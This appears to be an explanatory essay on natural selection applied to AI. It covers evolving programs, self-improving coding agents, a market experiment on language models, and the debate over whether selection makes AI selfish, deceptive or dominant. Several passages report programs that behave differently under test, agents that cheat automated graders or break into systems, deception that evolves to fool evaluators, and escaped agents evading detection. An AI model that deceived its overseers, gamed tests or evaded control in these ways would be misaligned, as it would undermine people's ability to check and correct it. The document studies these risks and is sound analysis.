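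Because running time was penalized, programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. During the test, one storage location in the chip held the input, which was nearly always above zero. When two programs met, that location always held zero. A few programs evolved to use this difference, stopping early during the test but running on when they had a chance to copy themselves. A programmer who had added the penalty to make programs efficient would have got some that were efficient only during the test.

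*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) proposes evolving AI in a simulated ecology with limited energy and no reward function. Zare argues that such systems could not game their designers' intentions, since there would be no reward to game. The experiment by Cicala and colleagues does not test this directly, because it rewarded correct answers. But it suggests that penalizing the use of a resource can also have results that a designer did not intend, since some programs evolved to save running time only where running time was penalized.

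Populations needed contact with each other to solve the harder formulas. When 5% of meetings were with a program from any population, solutions to easy formulas spread and became starting points for harder ones. Fully separate populations solved only the simplest kind of formula. Giving all 524,288 programs the same formula did not help much, and these runs solved at most 15 of the 32. The programs solved even more of the hard formulas when the researchers copied them, so self-copying was a handicap for getting useful work out of evolution.

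### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. People set these tests, while the system's agents write the variants.

The experiment started with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and code that let the model run commands and edit files. Only the code evolved, while the model stayed the same. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent read the records of its own attempts at the test tasks, proposed an improvement and programmed it into its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if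 its score was low. Agents with high scores and few offspring were more likely to become parents.

On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best. Progress soon slowed when the researchers used the original agent to design all the others. It also suffered when they dropped the archive and always built on the latest version. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so keeping only agents that improved on their parents would have ended that line.

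The improvement carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. But a run took about two weeks and was expensive, and Zhang and colleagues do not know whether a longer one would have kept improving the agents. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and could not change the rules for choosing parents.

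*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. This addresses the problem Harris identified, that a fit program can design poor successors. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, another later system, can edit even its own procedure for making changes. If this continues, people may control only the tests, and an experiment from October 2026 suggests that much can go wrong even then.

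### A market of language models

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let 20 AI agents earn a living by doing arithmetic. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers each round.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token condition, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was removed. To replace it, the software picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only this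 rewritten prompt.

At first, agents lost units at about the same rate in both markets. An agent with the first-round average accuracy of 37% lost 0.63 × 500 − 100 = 215 units per round in the accuracy condition. In the token condition, the average agent wrote 309 tokens and lost 209 units. At either rate, an agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

There was also a neutral condition, with no money, in which two agents chosen at random were replaced in each round and the parents were random too. Prompts still varied and were inherited, but none had an advantage. Without this comparison, a change that came from the way the model rewrites prompts could look like the work of selection. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

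| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (errors fined) | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token (length charged) | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral (no selection) | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Each market produced what it paid for. The surprise is the collapse in accuracy in the token condition, where nobody had penalised correct answers.

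The rise from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition was not statistically significant after correction for the study's twelve tests (*p* = 0.117), so it may be chance. But with only ten runs, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which would improve the answers without any selection. In Price's equation, this would be change during copying. If the neutral rise is real, it could account for about half of the improvement in the accuracy condition. It would also make the token result more impressive, because selection would have had to overcome an opposing tendency. Final accuracy differed significantly from the neutral condition in both markets. Answers in the accuracy condition were also longer than in the neutral condition, but not significantly so.

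### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy and length are correlated traits, meaning that they share a cause and so tend to change together under selection. Language models do long multiplication much better when they write out the intermediate steps, which takes more tokens. Among the 1,751 agents that answered at least one problem, the correlation between accuracy and length was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it.

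Selecting for one trait can also change another that is linked to it. Suppose half of the agents work silently, with 10% accuracy, and half show their working, with 90% accuracy. If a penalty on length means the silent agents are copied three times as often as the others, they will make up 75% of the next generation. Average accuracy will fall from 50% to 30%, even though accuracy had no effect on which agents were copied. Similarly, decades of selecting dairy cows for milk yield also made them less fertile.

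No agent had to plan any of this. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payment rule, and the agents got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. An agent with the prompt "You are a silent calculator" followed it and answered without working. The market kept that prompt and removed others. Someone who examined any single agent would have found it following its instructions and might have missed the trend, because the change was in which prompts were present.

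The trend is visible in the prompts. By the last rounds, agents in the token condition had instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy condition had "Double-check your calculations". In eight of the ten token runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

At 160 tokens per answer, even the winners in the token condition lost 60 units a round and would have gone bankrupt after about 17 rounds. They spread because their competitors went bankrupt sooner.

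The experiment allowed very little evolution. The accuracy condition replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, or about 18 in a run, which is less than one full turnover of the population. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from selection among the initial prompts. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task, and its customers kept paying for wrong answers indefinitely, whereas real customers would stop if they checked. The result is most relevant to work that nobody checks, such as summaries of documents that the reader will never open, where pressure to cut costs could lower quality in the same way.

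### Small worlds that run out of novelty

None of these populations had to survive outside an experiment. Ray later ran Tierra on many computers connected by the internet, but the programs still ran inside simulated machines. In every experiment, people provided the computing power and could stop the run at any time. A program that spread by itself would have to find computers, pay for them or break into them, and avoid deletion. The experiments show how quickly selection can work once copying is guaranteed, but they provide little evidence about how likely a program is to spread by itself.

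They also tend to stop producing anything new. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes open-ended evolution as a process that keeps producing novel and increasingly complex outcomes. Life on Earth has done this for billions of years, but most artificial systems reach a plateau, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025). In Tierra's long runs, when Ray gave neither short nor long programs an advantage, they stayed close to 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million steps. The most common lengths kept changing within that range, but Ray never saw a population leave it for much larger or smaller sizes. These runs do not support Zare's claim that evolution works in computers "with the same creative force" as in biology, for which Zare cites Tierra as evidence.

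One likely reason is that these worlds offer programs few ways to gain an advantage. Once a program copies itself quickly and resists parasites, further changes help it little. Cicala and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their programs got much further with 32 connected problems than with one. Their programs also had a fixed length of 32 bytes, which limits how complex a solution can become.

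Language models might let evolving programs get further, because they can suggest changes that draw on everything they learned in training, while Tierra relied on random bit flips. But 80 rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine and 25 rounds of a market are too few to tell. In both, the model stayed fixed, so evolution could only find better ways to use abilities the model already had. A stronger test would run for thousands of rounds, let the model's weights change and be inherited along with the prompts, and check whether new kinds of behaviour still appeared after the scores had levelled off. This would be difficult to check, because researchers usually have to decide in advance what to measure, and their measurements may miss new kinds of behaviour.

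## Would evolution turn machines against people?

In the simulated market that charged agents for every token, selection made them worse at arithmetic, although nobody had asked for wrong answers. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicts that competition in the real economy will have a comparable side effect on how AI systems treat people. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

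1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armed forces compete to have the most effective systems.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish and have no motive to cooperate with people.

In lecture slides from the following year, Hendrycks (2024) goes further and says that some misalignment is inevitable. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people want.

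### How competition could favour selfish agents

"Selfish" is a technical term here for any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often in ways that harm others, whatever the agent intends. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother can then have his cubs sooner. Such killings account for about a quarter of lion cub deaths, and a gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon die out. By the same definition, an AI that takes over someone's job can be selfish even if it has no concept of a human being.

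To show how competition might favour such behaviour, Hendrycks imagines companies that give similar agents different rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that the first can't. If it is good enough at not getting caught, it earns more, and other companies copy it. Agents that are hard to switch off also have an advantage. A company can easily remove an agent that does one small job, but not one that runs its payroll, stock and customer accounts, so more agents of the second sort will still be running years later. All this can happen even if the managers only want to keep up with their competitors and none of them wants a lawless or permanent agent.

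Many animals help each other, so Hendrycks also considers how evolution produces helpfulness and whether it could do so between AI and people. One way is through kinship. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives spreads when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. For full siblings *r* is one half, so giving up one offspring pays if a sibling gains more than two. An AI and a person inherit nothing from a common ancestor, which makes *r* zero, and no benefit to the person is then large enough. For two copies of the same model *r* is one, so helping a copy pays whenever the copy gains more than the helper loses. Kin selection would therefore make AI systems favour one another.

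Another way is reciprocity, or helping someone who is likely to return the favour. Hendrycks expects this to work only while people have something to offer. People often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, because a raven can do so little for them.

Critics disagree about where the argument fails:

- Boudry and Friederich accept that blind selection produces selfishness, but deny that AI is undergoing it.
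- Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, accept the link between evolution and selfishness and think that uncontrolled selection of AI may begin soon.
- Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, reject the first premise, because in their view natural selection very often leads species to cooperate.
- *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, objects to an assumption behind much of the debate, that advanced AI will behave like an evolved organism.

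### Tame dogs and fierce dogs

Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's three conditions to show that it applies to AI, and selective breeding also meets those conditions. But Hendrycks's examples of selfishness, such as lions and cuckoos, come from species that nobody bred. When people decide which animals reproduce, the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that systems even slightly better at serving people will multiply and that those that don't do what people want will soon die out.

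The word "selfish" causes similar trouble. One could say that cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by having puppies that people find irresistible. This might be selfish by Hendrycks's definition, since it spreads the spaniels' genes, but it threatens nobody. If the definition is broad enough to include spaniels, the first premise is easy to accept but gives little evidence of danger. If it includes only animals that harm others to get ahead, the premise is false for many domesticated species.

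Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Such systems would be extremely dangerous even though they were domesticated.

Hendrycks anticipated the objection about breeding. He argued that the people who select AI systems often have less freedom than they appear to, because a company that removes a profitable but selfish trait may lose customers to one that keeps it. Once businesses depend on a system, it may also be too late to select against its faults, just as nobody can now switch off the internet and rebuild it with better security. Hendrycks therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, because if people choose whatever keeps them competitive, competition in effect determines which systems are selected.

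Boudry and Friederich answer with two industries that have become safer while companies competed. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about crashes and regulators set standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, although early critics expected competition to lower its standards. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it can fail in far more ways and engineers understand it less well. But limited understanding is not new, since breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. They also had accidents, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

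Customers push a company to be safe when, like airline passengers, they are the ones who get hurt and can tell whose fault it was. But an agent that quietly breaks competition law for its buyer, or misleads people outside the buyer's company, harms others while the buyer profits. Buyers then have no reason to select against the trait, so regulators have to. The argument from domestication is therefore strong for rudeness, disobedience and careless mistakes, which annoy the buyer, but much weaker for harm to third parties.

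### Selecting for ability

Müller and colleagues object that people select different traits in AI than in livestock and crops. Breeders chose cows for milk and maize for the size of its stalks, and neither trait affects whether people can control the cows or the maize. People select AI for cognitive ability, and in a passage that Boudry quotes, this means "closing the very gap that enables human control". According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, thousands of years of breeding have made animals easier to control, while selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

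The contrast is slightly overstated. In 1956 the Brazilian geneticist Warwick Kerr imported African honeybees, which do well in the tropics, hoping to breed bees that produced more honey. The next year 26 swarms escaped and began to mate with local bees. Their descendants defend their nests much more fiercely than European honeybees, and by 1990 they had reached the United States. In seeking a useful trait, breeders had also brought in one that made the bees harder to manage. The case contradicts the claim that breeding never affected control, but it supports the worry behind that claim.

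Boudry replies that greater ability does not bring a wish to escape. Chess computers have improved for decades and now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. This is good evidence that skill does not create a drive for power, but weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only play chess. Companies want AI agents that can find faults in software, and an agent would use the same skill to get out of a restricted environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score and had the skills to break in, without any evolved wish for freedom.

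The most worrying trait in an AI that people were breeding would be the ability to deceive them, because an AI that understood how it was being selected could hide whatever they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would do this, but point out that it would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would also have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers responding effectively.

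Harris, in whose model people allocate computing power, describes how deception can evolve without a hidden motive. Suppose evaluators give marks out of 100. Program A does work worth 80 marks and receives 80. Program B's work is worth only 75, but its confident tone adds 10 marks, so it receives 85 and gets more computing power. A later program that does work worth 80 in the same confident tone receives 90 and beats both. When usefulness and deception each add to fitness, selection increases both. The programs get better both at their jobs and at seeming good at them, so evaluators who see real improvement have little reason to suspect deception.

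Harris suggests basing the decisions on well-defined computational tasks instead of human judgment, since a confident tone doesn't raise the score on an automatic test. That would help, but an automatic scorer graded the agents in OpenAI's hacking tests, and they still got many of their answers by cheating. Harris also finds that if there is no limit to how much harm a program can do, selection for the fittest programs can end in catastrophe even when fitter programs are usually more useful.

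*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) raises a similar worry about safety tests. In its simulation, each of a model's "beliefs" has one value for how well it does on an alignment test and another for how good its real effects are. Repeated testing can spread deceptive beliefs through the whole population, because the test selects beliefs by their scores, even when their effects are worse than those scores suggest.

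Boudry thinks selection works against deception in practice. When a company finds that its model misleads people, it retrains the model, and newer models have done better on alignment tests. Boudry also doubts that many reported cases are deception. Language models learn from human writing, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story.

The balance between these two forces depends on how often tests catch deceptive models and how much deception otherwise helps them. Suppose honest models always pass, and a test removes half of the deceptive ones in each generation. The deceptive models can then increase their share only if customers or evaluators copy each survivor more than twice as often as an honest model. That is a very large advantage, so Boudry's optimism would be justified. If the test catches only one deceptive model in twenty, an advantage of a little over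 5% is enough (1/0.95 ≈ 1.053). Rising scores on alignment tests cannot show which case applies, because models can score higher either by becoming more honest or by becoming harder to catch.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry first answered Müller and colleagues in a long essay, which *Quillette* also published in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. *PNAS* published a condensed version in July, titled *Domesticated, not feral*.

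In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They also argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain further abilities, including copying themselves with heritable variation. They acknowledge that the self-copying seen in tests so far did not result from evolution, but say that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

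Boudry answers that people who apply the precautionary principle count the risks of a new technology but overlook the benefits lost by avoiding it. Opposition to nuclear power kept coal plants running, and their pollution killed tens of thousands of people. Some countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry allows for a narrower principle, defended by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

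Both sides have a point, because they have different measures in mind. The Rio Declaration recommends only cost-effective measures, and preparing for the worst case regardless of cost goes well beyond that. But Boudry's examples are useful technologies that people gave up, whereas society would lose little by banning the release of AI agents that copy themselves, a ban Boudry supports. The disagreement is about a broader demand. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete". This would presumably end the free copying and modification of open models, and people would lose much more than under the narrower ban.

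Rana and Singh offer something between a narrow ban and complete control. They would look for five properties in an AI system:

- It can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Something selects, such as a benchmark, a market or the need to avoid detection.
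- It has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented computers.

Developers of powerful agents would keep records of each system's ancestry, and an agent would need approval to obtain cloud computing or deploy itself. The advantage of this proposal is that regulators could apply it based on what a system can do, without first deciding whether Boudry or Müller is right about how near the danger is.

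### Why imperfect eradication breeds resistance

If AI agents did begin to reproduce by themselves, people would try to delete them, and Müller and colleagues expect those attempts to make the survivors harder to delete. They compare this with antibiotics. Suppose a patient carries ten billion bacteria, of which one in a million is partly resistant to a drug. Each round of treatment kills 99% of the ordinary cells and 50% of the resistant ones:

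| Rounds of treatment | Ordinary cells | Resistant cells | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 100 million | 5,000 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 1 million | 2,500 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,250 | 11% |
| 4 | 100 | 625 | 86% |

One ordinary cell in 100 survives each round, compared with one resistant cell in two, so every round multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary cells by 50. After three rounds there is still only one resistant cell for every eight ordinary ones, but after four there are more than six resistant cells for every ordinary one. The drug makes resistance more common by killing a larger share of the ordinary cells, without making any cell resistant.

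At the same time, the treatment seems to be a great success, because only about 725 of the ten billion cells remain. If the treatment stops there and the immune system doesn't kill the survivors, they multiply, and most of the new infection is resistant. The same drug now kills only about half of the cells each round, so they need to double just once between rounds to keep their numbers steady.

The outcome also depends on how many bacteria the patient started with. If there had been only a million, with a single resistant cell among them, that cell would have had a one in sixteen chance of surviving four rounds, so the treatment would probably have cleared the infection. Imperfect control always favours whatever can escape it, but it can still succeed if the population is small enough. Vaccination and quarantine eradicated smallpox, although neither was ever perfect. This is a strong reason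 to act against escaped AI agents while there are hundreds of copies rather than millions.

Doctors can also prevent resistance by using several drugs at once. If one cell in a million resists each of two drugs, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one cell in a trillion resists both, and a population of ten billion cells will probably contain none. Defenders could likewise combine several methods of finding escaped agents, such as scanning for known files, watching for unusual electricity use and tracing payments for computing time. But these methods might not be independent, because general intelligence could help an agent evade all of them.

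Escaped agents could evolve resistance only if their copies differed. If every copy is identical, a scanner that detects one can detect them all, just as a single disease can destroy a field of genetically identical plants. Unlike bacteria, agents that edited their own copies wouldn't need a lucky mutation if they could find out how the scanner worked and write a version that avoided it.

### Parasites and computer viruses

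Boudry agrees that escaped AI systems would be very hard to eradicate, but expects a long arms race rather than a disaster. Computer viruses are the closest comparison. The writer of a new virus has an advantage for a while, and some viruses change their code to avoid detection. But defenders update their protection long before every computer is infected, and decades of this contest have not produced a catastrophe. In nature, too, parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, and viruses often become less deadly over time.

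In the classic example, scientists released the myxoma virus in Australia in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years less deadly strains had become the most common. Mosquitoes carry the virus from one rabbit to another, so a strain that kills its host within days has less time to spread than one whose host lives for weeks. The rabbits also evolved resistance, and the species survived, although the virus had killed hundreds of millions of them.

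The myxoma virus became milder because that helped it to spread, but selection does not favour mildness in the same way in parasites that do not depend on keeping a host alive. Probably the worst known case is a chytrid fungus that attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians, which biologists have linked to the presumed extinction of about 90 species. It infects hundreds of species and can survive for a time in water, so it can kill the last members of a vulnerable species and persist in hardier ones. An AI system that needed people to run its power stations would be more like the virus, while one that could maintain itself would be more like the fungus.

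The record of computer viruses is reassuring, but viruses are a different kind of opponent from evolving AI. Human programmers write most new strains, so the contest so far has been mainly between people. Scrambling a virus's code changes its appearance but not what it does. An agent that could invent new methods of attack and pass them on to its copies would adapt much faster. Boudry expects obedient AI systems to hunt down the escaped ones. This may well work, but the obedient systems would have to be at least as capable as the escaped ones. People would therefore need to be able to breed AI for great ability and obedience at the same time, which Müller and colleagues doubt they can do.

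Boudry sees one way people could permanently lose the arms race, which is if an escaped AI improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond. Boudry considers this very implausible because nothing like it happens in other kinds of evolution, but mentions the awkward precedent of early humans using intelligence and technology to drive several large mammals to extinction. Boudry answers that people, unlike mammoths, would have clever allies in their domesticated AI.

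### Do machines need people?

Blake Richards, a computer scientist at McGill University, and three colleagues wrote their essay in 2023, after hundreds of experts had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One colleague, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, later worked on the experiments in which self-copying programs arose from random code. Richards and colleagues deny that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones, and they cite the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, as a case of the reverse. At that time, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, including many animals more intelligent than plants.

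According to Richards and colleagues, one species drives another to extinction in three ways: competing for its resources, overhunting or overconsuming it, or changing its climate or surroundings. They argue that AI is doing none of these. It does not compete with people for resources, since people supply its electricity, chips and cables. It cannot hunt people unless they give it weapons. Its effect on the climate depends on how much infrastructure people decide to build. An advanced AI would presumably understand that it needed people, as people need the plants that make their oxygen, and would want to preserve them. Mutualism, a relationship from which both species benefit, would then be much more likely than conflict.

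The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research takes the opposite view, arguing that AI systems and people need some of the same resources and that any system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert what people need to survive. The two views apply to different situations. As long as people decide how much electricity a data centre gets, AI depends on them for resources. It would compete with them if it could obtain resources without anyone's permission.

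Mutualism can arise even between species that could harm each other. *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes gelada monkeys in Ethiopia that let wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. The wolves leave them alone, apparently because they catch more rodents near the monkeys, and the monkeys may gain protection from other predators. The essay adds that the wolves and monkeys are relatively close in power. People and AI might have such an arrangement now, but it would be less secure if one side became far more powerful.

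Hendrycks agrees with Richards and colleagues more than their conclusions suggest. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity will last as long as people are useful to AI. Richards and colleagues say that an AI might decide people were superfluous if machines did all the mining, shipping, chipmaking and construction. They think this is far off and expect each step towards it to give people a chance to intervene. So they disagree mainly about how soon machines could do without human labour and whether people would use those chances, and biology provides little evidence on either question.

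### Harm, domination and extinction

People who say that AI could "turn against" humanity may mean harm, in which people suffer or die; domination, in which AI systems make the decisions that shape people's lives and people can no longer take those decisions back; or extinction, in which nobody is left. Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the others. Szathmáry mentions the last two together, warning that evolving AI could "replace or at least dominate humans".

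An agent can harm people without being intelligent or selfish. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. Richards and colleagues think extinction is extremely unlikely, but they accept that AI could be involved in the deaths of millions, for instance if a government put a flawed system in charge of nuclear weapons. An evolving program that spread through hospital computers could kill people without gaining anything from their deaths. This kind of harm has many precedents and is by far the most likely of the three outcomes.

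Hendrycks mostly describes domination. People first check everything an agent does. After months without mistakes they check less, then they give it vaguer instructions, and eventually they give it a bank account and the power to hire and dismiss staff. Companies that refuse to do this fall behind. Each of these decisions can be sensible, and the agent never needs to seek power, because people keep handing it over. *Instrumental succession* likewise describes a gradual transfer of agency to AI and warns against assuming that AI will have the motives of an evolved animal. If that is right, breeding AI to be unselfish would not prevent domination. Domination may even come sooner, since people are quicker to trust a perfectly obliging system.

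Machines could also dominate people but leave them comfortable, as Butler expected in 1863. Hendrycks thinks domination might at least leave people feeble and dependent on systems they no longer understand.

Extinction would require much more, because people live on every continent and some would survive almost any disaster. The myxoma virus did not eliminate Australia's rabbits, despite a death rate above 99%. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would be left, roughly the population of Germany. To kill the survivors, machines would have to pursue them deliberately or make the planet uninhabitable.

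Machines' need for human labour would protect people only from machines that took it into account. A very intelligent system might see that it could not survive without the people who repair its power stations. A simple self-copying program could not foresee this, and natural selection would not make up for that, because a variant that used up shared resources faster would outgrow the others until the power failed.

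## Would this be a major transition in evolution, and could people be part of it?

Two lineages that need the same resources can stop being rivals. Mitochondria descend from bacteria and are now so much a part of human cells that a person dies within minutes if they stop working. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that people and AI might combine in a similar way to form an evolutionary individual, a unit that reproduces and undergoes natural selection as a whole. Müller and colleagues also think AI could bring about a major transition, but they are mainly concerned with machines that evolve outside human control. Biologists use two sets of criteria for major transitions, and the answer depends on which one applies.

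### From eight transitions to a stricter test

Szathmáry and the British biologist John Maynard Smith developed the theory in the 1990s. In *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995), they described the transitions as changes in how living things store and transmit information, and noted that many also turned independent replicators into parts of a larger unit. They counted eight:

1. from replicating molecules to groups of them inside compartments
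2. from separate genes to chromosomes
3. from RNA, which both carried information and did chemical work, to DNA and proteins, which divide these jobs
4. from simple cells to complex cells with a nucleus
5. from asexual clones to sexual populations
6. from single-celled organisms to animals, plants and fungi
7. from solitary animals to colonies with castes that do not reproduce
8. from primate societies to human societies with language

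Language changed how people pass on information, but speakers still have children of their own, so no larger unit took over reproduction. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, critics objected that the list of major transitions mixed different kinds of event. Szathmáry and three co-authors later acknowledged that the term covers both the appearance of a new inheritance system and the appearance of a new level of individual. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) write in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* that these two processes often, but not always, coincide.

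Many biologists now study only transitions that produce a new individual. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) gives two conditions for such a transition. The parts must depend on each other so much that they can replicate only together, and there must be very little conflict between them. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, meets both conditions. The aphids cannot survive without it, and because it passes from mother to offspring, it multiplies best by helping them reproduce. Slime moulds do not qualify, although their cells gather into a single body when food runs out. The cells can live separately for many generations, and some cheat by leaving the work to others. Human gut bacteria and human societies meet neither condition.

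### Machines that evolve on their own

Under the broad criterion, the evolution of machines could reasonably count as a major transition. People already store hereditary information in model weights and program code, but they also do most of the copying and editing, so these files are still part of human culture. If AI systems copied and altered their own files without human involvement, information could pass between generations without any living carrier. In *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks accepts that an entirely new realm of intelligent life would count as a major transition.

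The narrow test requires that programs that used to copy themselves separately become able to do so only as a group. A new lineage is not enough. New viruses appear all the time and evolve quickly, but nobody calls each one a major transition. Today's teams of AI agents are far from meeting this test. One model may plan a job while a second writes the code and a third checks it, but a developer can take out the one that writes code and use it elsewhere.

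Müller and colleagues see similarities between current trends in AI and past transitions. AI systems are becoming larger and more complex, new training methods reorganise how they process information, and teams of agents make it harder to decide what counts as a single AI. Brooks replies that similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a transition. That seems right, since a blue whale is much larger than its land-living ancestors but is an individual in the same sense as they were.

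### How people and AI might merge

Rainey does not expect groups of people to become evolutionary individuals by themselves, because members would keep gaining from breaking burdensome rules, but thinks a union of people and AI is much more likely. Growing dependence would lead to division of labour and shared reproduction, and then to selection on the union as a whole. Rainey models this sequence on the evolution of the complex cell.

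The two microbes probably began with a loose, possibly hostile, association and came to depend on each other only later. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology lists early signs that people are coming to depend on AI in a similar way. AI already influences whom they meet, which jobs they get and what education they receive. Managing without it becomes harder as they rely on it more to remember, decide and coordinate.

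In the cell, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a decentralised AI acting as the nucleus and coordinating people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people would supply energy, bodies and offspring.

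Shared reproduction is the hardest step, because AI systems do not have children. Rainey's solution is a hypothetical law that would require everyone to have an AI device, and require parents to copy the contents of theirs to a new device for each child, including whatever its algorithms had learned from them. The AI would not have to pass through eggs or sperm. Families would differ in their AI, children would resemble their parents in this respect, and some combinations of person and AI would leave more children than others. The combination would then meet Lewontin's three conditions.

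Rainey calls an outside arrangement of this kind a scaffold. It makes a group evolve as a unit before the group can do so by itself. To show this, Rainey's colleagues mixed red and green fluorescent bacteria in 60 small wells, where an equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept 30 communities, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities, the mixtures survived.

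The bacteria did nothing to keep the colours balanced. By chance alone, a sample of 100 cells from an equal mixture will often contain as few as 45 red ones or as many as 55. The researchers corrected for this by throwing away the least balanced communities. In computer models of a similar process, the two types evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable even after the outside selection stops. Rainey expects people and AI to follow the same course, with a law starting the process and mutual dependence eventually making the law unnecessary. The experiment is good evidence that outside selection can keep two lineages together, but the claim that they would later stay together without it rests on the models.

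Tools have affected human survival for much longer than AI has, but Rainey argues that AI differs from a tool like a hammer, which can hardly respond to its user. AI learns from people and changes what they do in turn, which could make each adapt to the other much faster. Rainey also suggests that children should perhaps inherit AI from only one parent, as they normally inherit mitochondria only from the mother. If mitochondria came from both parents, the two sets could compete inside the child and harm it. Governments or religious groups could also misuse the compulsory copying to insert algorithms that serve their own aims.

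### Why a beaver dam does not qualify

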